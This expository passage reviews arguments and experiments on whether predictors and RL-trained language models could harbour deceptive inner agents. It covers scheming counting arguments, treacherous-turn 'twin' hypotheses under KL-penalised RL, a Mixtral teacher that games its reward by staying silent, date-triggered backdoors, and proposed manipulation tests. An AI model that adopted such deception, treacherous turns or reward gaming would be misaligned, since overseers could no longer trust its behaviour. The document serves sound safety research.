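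Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. They take a real network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions get nearly every other sum wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on new problems, but it didn't. Networks can represent such bad functions. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training data and little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training still ended at a network that got 98.5% of the new data right, even though many of the bad networks were close by.

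They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour any of them. Without it, they see little reason to expect scheming to arise by itself, and put the probability at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody refutes arguments that weight all functions equally, so it does not apply to Christiano's argument, which uses the universal prior and weights programs by length. Weighting by length amounts to counting random strings of bits. It correctly predicts that learners will generalize, because many more random strings begin with a given short program than with a given long one.

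Byrnes made a general version of this reply, calling counting and simplicity two ways of describing the same thing. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a description stops after "is", the random bits that follow supply the goal. So "pick a goal at random" is a simple specification, and most of the goals it produces are bad.

His critic asked what the counting adds once simplicity has set the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong. The critic also cited an AI trained on a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although countless stranger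 rules would also have fitted the new games.

Byrnes answered that an AI capable of scheming could fit any training data, whatever its goal, by giving the right answers until training ended. But he agreed that the game-playing AI was far too simple to do this, and he wasn't sure that scheming was a good way to think about the best language models either. He said that counting goals adds almost nothing if other evidence rules out scheming. His reply therefore defends the argument against the parody, but it assumes the AI can already scheme.

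*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the related objection that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. It illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line is drawn from one point on the circle to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point on it as the line's midpoint, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

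A reader replied that the choice hardly matters for AI, because friendly goals are rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. The reader imagined trying every possible setting of an enormous network's parameters and keeping those that produce a superintelligence, and expected only a tiny fraction of these to be friendly.

The post's author thought this a more reasonable starting point but compared it with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, almost none would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet mice have legs because evolution selected for them. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought this evidence gets weaker the less the count resembles how people actually train AI.

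The choice of universal machine can reverse a forecast from the universal prior. For a language model, the network's design and training procedure play the same role as the universal machine, so showing that agents are simple on some Turing machine doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

### An agent inside an imitator

Christiano's 2020 version of the argument requires only that the network contain a goal-directed reasoner. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even such a reasoner is unlikely in a system trained to imitate people. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be imitating people very poorly. A critic answered that we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly gained that much power.

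In their more detailed argument, Cohen and Hutter suppose that the network contains an inner agent, a part that decides what to compute next with the goal of making an accurate prediction. This agent needs some idea of what its choices affect. It could assume that they affect only the rest of the calculation, or that they affect the Earth through the computer it runs on. Before the calculation ends, its choices have had no visible effect outside, so both assumptions fit its experience. But the second needs an extra rule connecting its choices to one particular computer on Earth. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would settle on the first and have no reason to try to influence the world.

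They also doubt that a deceptive inner agent could survive training. While it is pretending, its only job is to approve the output of whichever part of the network imitates humans, and an inert component could do that just as well. Gradient descent should therefore degrade the agent or repurpose its parameters. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It is weaker still if the agent does useful work, as in Christiano's version, where training favours the agent because it forecasts well.

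### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers first train the models in use in 2026 to predict text, then train them heavily with reinforcement learning, so the models are not pure imitators. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers or actions and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that uses tools and observes the results has direct evidence that its outputs affect the world. This removes a central premise of Cohen and Hutter's case, which they limit to imitation.

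Developers often add a penalty for moving the new model too far from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the base model would produce an answer one time in 1,024 and the new model always produces it, the divergence is 10 bits.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that training with this penalty aims at an updated version of the base model, with the reward acting as evidence. The target is:

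new probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the first earns a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the second answer's probability rises to about 45%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99.96%. With no penalty, training tends to collapse the model onto its highest-scoring outputs.

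On this account, a model lightly trained on a reward is still a predictor, and the reward acts much like a prompt for high-scoring text. Asking for unlikely things is therefore still dangerous. If honest sources almost never score very highly, demanding a very high score shifts probability towards any sources that do, including manipulative ones.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trustworthy people. Every hypothesis about how these people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and from then on predicts that they will do whatever earns the most reward. The twin's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two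 hypotheses, so it doesn't change their relative weights.

If the twins are 30 bits longer, they have about a billionth of the weight, so someone who only sampled from the imitator would almost never see their behaviour. But a system trained for reward can adopt that behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about 30 bits in total. Most of that divergence comes at the start, because the first odd actions raise the probability that the imitator assigns to the twins, and therefore to further odd actions.

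More training data barely helps. It rules out some simple triggers, since an event that has already happened can't be the trigger, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly. Like Christiano's agents, the twins predict perfectly and then start behaving differently, but they don't require another universe or anyone who wants to manipulate others.

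The paper also reports a test of part of this on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI trained for the test played a teacher, and the base model played a student. The teacher earned a reward when another program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone, and it had a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of about 29 bits, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, so the teacher reliably got half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the base model predicted silence, so the rest used very little.

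With half the budget, the teacher's behaviour changed in the same direction, but it kept the student silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the silent teacher's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly said nothing, yet the smaller budget allowed behaviour about that rare.

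The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that Mixtral is close to an ideal Bayesian. The silence involved no hidden goal, and the paper describes the result as bad but not catastrophic.

In theory, replacing the base model with Cohen's imitator that asks for help would solve the problem. As long as the true hypothesis stays on that imitator's list, a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the human. But the authors knew of no practical way to build such an imitator.

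If the theorem carries over to real networks, a malign hypothesis's small share of the weight is less reassuring under reinforcement learning than it was for pure prediction. A hypothesis with a billionth of the weight has almost no effect on a base model's forecasts, but reinforcement learning can make its behaviour common if that behaviour earns reward. This doesn't specifically favour simulators in another universe, because the training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including silence.

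Heavy reinforcement learning also weakens the case for treating a prompt purely as evidence about the world. The invented textbook calculation assumes a model that reports what probably follows from the prompt, but a model trained this way gives the kind of answer that has scored well. Christiano's worry that training might find a reasoner with its own goal applies more directly here, because this training rewards the pursuit of goals. That worry doesn't depend on the network resembling Solomonoff induction.

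## Experiments on trained networks

Researchers have tested parts of the analogy between networks and Solomonoff induction. The simplest approach is to train a network on the output of random programs, so that the data approximately follow the universal prior.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs, symbol by symbol, for up to 256 symbols. They built a small programming language with seven instructions and ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Training used about 64 million sequences. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes each, including the transformer, the design behind current language models.

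Random generation favours short programs, so a network that predicted the programs' outputs as well as possible would have to weight explanations much as the universal prior does. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that training converges on a version of Solomonoff induction if the data is unlimited and the network can represent the ideal predictor and find it during training. They call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

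Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's score, so the experiments used a rough substitute: the loss of a predictor that gives each sequence the same probability as the program that generated it. If the program has a probability of 2^(−40), this predictor loses 40 bits. All the networks lost less than this benchmark on average, although they never saw the programs. Larger networks did better, and every network did worse on the output of longer programs. The benchmark is easier to beat than the ideal predictor's score because it counts only one program per sequence, and several programs may print the same sequence.

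A second experiment compared networks exactly with the best possible predictor. Each sequence of 0s and 1s came from a random rule that set the chance of the next digit from the last few digits. The best possible predictor for such data averages over all such rules, as Solomonoff induction averages over programs. The largest transformer matched that predictor's performance. But when the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 digits, the transformers failed, while the LSTM, an older kind of network, did much better.

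The experiment shows that a network can learn to average over hypotheses when its training data reward this. But the preference for short programs came from the random generator, so the experiment doesn't show that networks have such a preference of their own. A civilization also couldn't evolve in a program with 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) later tested whether this kind of training helps with real data. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random parameters, which made the characters partly predictable, and trained a transformer on the results. Without further training, the transformer beat chance on all six simple datasets used to test it, and larger versions did better. On some datasets it also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from at most five earlier ones.

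In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers from random parameters. The generator wrote programs, and the learner predicted their output. They rewarded the generator for programs that pushed the learner's parameters further in the direction they had recently been moving. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

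The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computation, although it never trained on any of them. (The team did use its scores on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.)

For comparison, the team also trained learners on programs drawn at random from a fixed prior that, much like the universal prior, favours short programs. These learners improved far more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, the team found some that printed arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none that printed the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5). The generator in the main experiment had found a Fibonacci program by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one.

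With 164 million draws from the universal prior, one can expect to see a particular program only if its weight is at least about 2^(−27). Xu estimated 128 bits for a Game of Life universe containing agents, so that program would turn up about once in 2^128 draws. A network could therefore be trained on random programs without encountering such agents, even if they dominated the ideal prior.

### Simplicity without random programs

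Language models train on human text, so any preference for short programs beyond what the text supports must come from the network's design and training procedure. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measured this preference in small networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions. The team set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

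Simple functions came up far more often than they would have if every function were equally likely. The strength of this preference depended on the spread of the random parameters. With a very wide spread, the team estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But complex functions came up much more often than with narrower spreads, and gradient descent could not overcome this.

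Like the choice of universal machine, the spread of the starting parameters thus changes the prior probabilities of functions that fit the same data. Although the simplest functions were 10^25 times as likely as an average one, each had a probability of only about 3 in 100 trillion, because an average function has a probability of 2^(−128). The experiment is good evidence that networks favour simple functions in general, but it can't show whether a large network would favour one elaborate hypothesis over another that is 30 bits longer.

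A trained network can also favour simple explanations while reading a prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes transformers trained on tasks in which a more flexible kind of rule can always reproduce a simpler one, as a curve can reproduce a straight line. The transformers consistently used the simplest kind that was sufficient to explain the prompt.

Bayes' rule explains why this is good prediction. Suppose two kinds of rule start with equal weight. The simple kind allows 10 patterns and the flexible kind allows 1,000, including those 10, with all patterns equally likely within each kind. If one of the 10 appears, its probability was 1/10 under the simple kind and only 1/1,000 under the flexible kind, so the simple kind is now 100 times as probable as the flexible one.

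The same effect would count against a vague hypothesis such as "someone chose these data for their own purposes", which allows almost any data, but not against a hypothesis in which manipulators give the data the same probabilities as the honest hypothesis until they betray the user.

### What networks can represent

Some theorems connect networks to program length more directly, but they concern what a network could compute, or the best solution that training could in principle find. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a language model fed its own output can run any algorithm, even before training, when its parameters are random. Training makes it easier to find a prompt that makes the model run a particular algorithm. A model's ability to run a program that contains agents is therefore no evidence that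 training would select such a program.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, comes closer to training. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters slightly at every step. Musat studied transformers that apply the same block of operations repeatedly, have unlimited memory, and store each parameter with fixed precision. For such a network to compute a given function:

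smallest weight norm ≈ K / log₂ K

K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the function. The weight norm is roughly a count of the non-zero parameters, with larger parameters counting for more. The logarithm appears because a parameter's position also carries information. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so a function whose shortest program is about a million bits long would need a norm of roughly 50,000.

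If training found the best possible balance between fitting the data and keeping the norm small, the resulting network would compress the data about as well as the single most probable hypothesis under the universal prior. Solomonoff induction also keeps less probable hypotheses. In the earlier example with programs of 10 and 13 bits, it gives the longer program a ninth of the weight, while a predictor that keeps only the most probable hypothesis gives it none. If that hypothesis were the agents' program, the predictor would have no honest hypothesis to compare it with, and Cohen's safeguard, which relies on disagreement between hypotheses, would never ask for help.

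The theorem is too coarse to determine which program would win. Under the theorem, the ratio between the two sides of the formula approaches 1 as K grows. For a million-bit program, a 1% error in the ratio is roughly 10,000 bits, far more than many of the disputed leads.

Musat also does not address whether gradient descent reaches the best solution. Random parameters do not reproduce the universal prior. If one draws each parameter independently, then as the network grows, either networks with small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever print anything.

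Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, took the opposite approach and looked for a training objective that would favour short descriptions. They proved that there are objectives for transformers whose best solutions compress any data as well as possible, up to a constant, as computing resources grow. But they found that optimizing such an objective could be difficult. Even if someone succeeded, the result would apply only to networks trained with the new objective, and developers normally use a different one.

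*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defends the analogy in its title. But according to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), there is no general mathematical equivalence between language models and Solomonoff induction. A transformer applies a finite set of learned operations and doesn't average over programs. Both papers could be right, because any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal machine, as Sterkenburg observed.

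### Learning and search inside a network

Christiano's 2020 argument depends on a network containing a reasoner that predicts better than the training procedure does. Networks trained only to predict develop their own learning procedures. Cowsik and colleagues showed this by giving their learner examples of sums in a prompt, without changing its parameters.

At first the learner predicted the numbers that were most common overall. Then it began copying numbers from the prompt, made several confident mistakes, and became much less certain. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of each sum right, and after eight it also got the first four right. It also learned to reverse strings and to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

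The reader of Wyeth's post who worried about fast programs had predicted that a search might find a learning algorithm with its own prior and possibly its own goals. This learner has a prior of sorts, since it tries common numbers and copying before addition, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it has goals.

In very small networks, researchers can work out what procedure the network has learned. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained transformers to fit straight-line relationships from examples in a prompt. A single simplified layer learned to do nearly the same calculation as one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent had thus produced a network that runs a small version of gradient descent internally, with the sole objective of fitting the numbers in the prompt.

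*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of look-ahead in the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search through possible games, and the network learns in training to imitate the results of that search. The team studied the network without the search.

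Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to identify the best chess move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time in positions where the network rated a single line of play as best. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity on squares involved in future moves. In certain positions, this had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

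A language model can plan ahead too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often considers possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse. When they suppressed the internal activity for a planned word, the model ended the line with a different word. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained as an assistant, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

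These procedures are very different from the agents in the malign prior argument. The chess network searches for good moves because it was trained to imitate them, and its search ends when it outputs one. To manipulate a user, it would also have to represent the people who use its output, prefer some of their decisions to others, and give up accuracy to get the decision it preferred. None of these studies found anything like that. The results fit Cohen and Hutter's view that an inner agent would treat its choices as affecting only the calculation, but they fit equally well if there is no inner agent.

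### Working out who wrote a text

The 2022 argument about hidden AIs requires a base model to infer what kind of author or world produced its prompt, and that inference to change its predictions, but it doesn't require the network to have goals.

Codex, an OpenAI model with up to 12 billion parameters, was trained on public code. In an early experiment, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it prompts containing subtle bugs. Codex then wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt asked for correct code, and the gap grew with model size.

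A predictor that takes the bugs as evidence of a careless programmer would behave this way, but so could one that copies the style of nearby code without modelling an author. The difference has little effect on forecasts of the model's behaviour on ordinary code. It is important to the argument about hidden AIs, because a model that only copies local style wouldn't reproduce the plans of a manipulator whose text looks honest.

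Models can also recognize some AI-written text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own writing from that of people and other models with better than chance accuracy. But these models were trained as assistants and were asked explicitly. The result doesn't show that a base model infers unprompted whether an AI wrote its prompt, or that such an inference would change how it continues the text.

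The evidence on dates is more direct. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate news headlines from before and after a model's training data ended, and the probes were right about 90% of the time. Later headlines may contain unfamiliar names and events, so a probe could succeed even if the model has no clear representation of the future.

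The team then trained models to behave differently when they saw headlines from after their training data ended, a small-scale treacherous turn triggered by the date. The researchers trained this behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment shows that a network can represent it, not that ordinary training produces it. Further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers was effective at removing it.

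These results, together with the GPT-3.5 article that ended by naming an AI as its author, show that models pick up clues about authors and dates, which makes the first step of the 2022 argument plausible. The argument also depends on the probability a base model gives to a hidden manipulative AI and on how much an unlikely prompt raises that probability. None of these experiments measured either quantity.

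### The record of improving prediction

Base models are improving at prediction much faster than they used to. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods harness what the predictor has learned.

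The measure is log-perplexity, another name for average loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all the tokens in the test text.

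OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculated for the evaluation organization METR that the models' loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 50% would give it about 51% a year later at the earlier rate, and about 58% at the recent rate.

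Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. In December, Kaplan (2026) published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This curve also falls over time.

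Faster progress in prediction makes the question more pressing, because a hidden manipulator can influence a forecast only if the model can work out what the manipulator would do. But a lower loss doesn't show whether a model is more or less open to manipulation, because loss is an average and rare failures barely change it. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/2 on one token in a million, its average loss rises by about 0.000006, which is 25,000 times smaller than a year's improvement at the recent rate.

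An agent waiting for an important decision wouldn't cause even that small increase on a test set of ordinary code, because it would predict the code as accurately as it could. If training had found the inner reasoner that Christiano described in 2020, the loss would fall because the reasoner predicted well, and the loss curve would look the same as one from a harmless improvement.

Kaplan notes that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's base models scored about the same from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot even if its base model's loss hardly does.

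### What a direct test would need

There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent inside one of a predictor's hypotheses steers the predictor's forecasts. The closest experiments either train networks on random programs too small to contain agents or deliberately plant the bad behaviour.

Researchers could test the mechanism on a small scale, using a predictor with few enough hypotheses that they could calculate every weight exactly. One hypothesis would be a program that simulates a small world and reports what a sensor in it records. Another would be a program that simulates a different world containing a planner, which could study the first world and write to the second program's output. A user would choose between two actions based on the predictor's forecast, and the planner would prefer one of them.

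The researchers would then check whether the planner copied the sensor until the decision and then falsified the forecast, and how much weight its program had at that moment. They would also need a control program that follows a fixed instruction to switch to the same false forecast at the same moment. If the planner's program were shorter than the control, having goals would have saved bits, as Xu's reply about treacherous turns requires. Finally, they could train a network on data from these worlds and see whether it made the same false forecasts at decisions it had never seen.

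In Christiano's argument, agents evolve from simple laws, so specifying them takes no extra bits. No feasible experiment could run a world long enough for that to happen, so the researchers would have to write the planner themselves and decide how many bits to count for it. The prior would be malign if they chose a small number and safe if they chose a large one. The test could show that the mechanism works and reveal steps that fail for unexpected reasons, but it couldn't determine how much weight such agents have in the universal prior.

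A test of the 2022 argument looks more practical. Researchers could invent a large set of fictional countries and train a base model on news reports from them. In 1% of the countries, a forger would control the news and want readers to buy shares in a certain company. Suppose the forger stages some striking event half the time, and the event happens in one honest country in a thousand. Given a report of the event, the probability that a forger staged it is:

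(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The researchers would give the model a report of the event and see whether it continued by recommending the shares. To separate inference from memory, they would leave every staged example of this event out of the training data but include plenty of text about the forger's goals and methods. A model that reasoned about the forger would recommend the shares much more often than one that only repeated what usually follows the event, which would continue with an honest report.

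Experimenters would also have to look inside the model. If they found internal activity that seemed to represent the forger, suppressing it should make the recommendations disappear. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes would show whether better predictors are easier to manipulate in this way. A negative result from a small model would be weak evidence about a large one, because the small model might be unable to work out what the forger would do.
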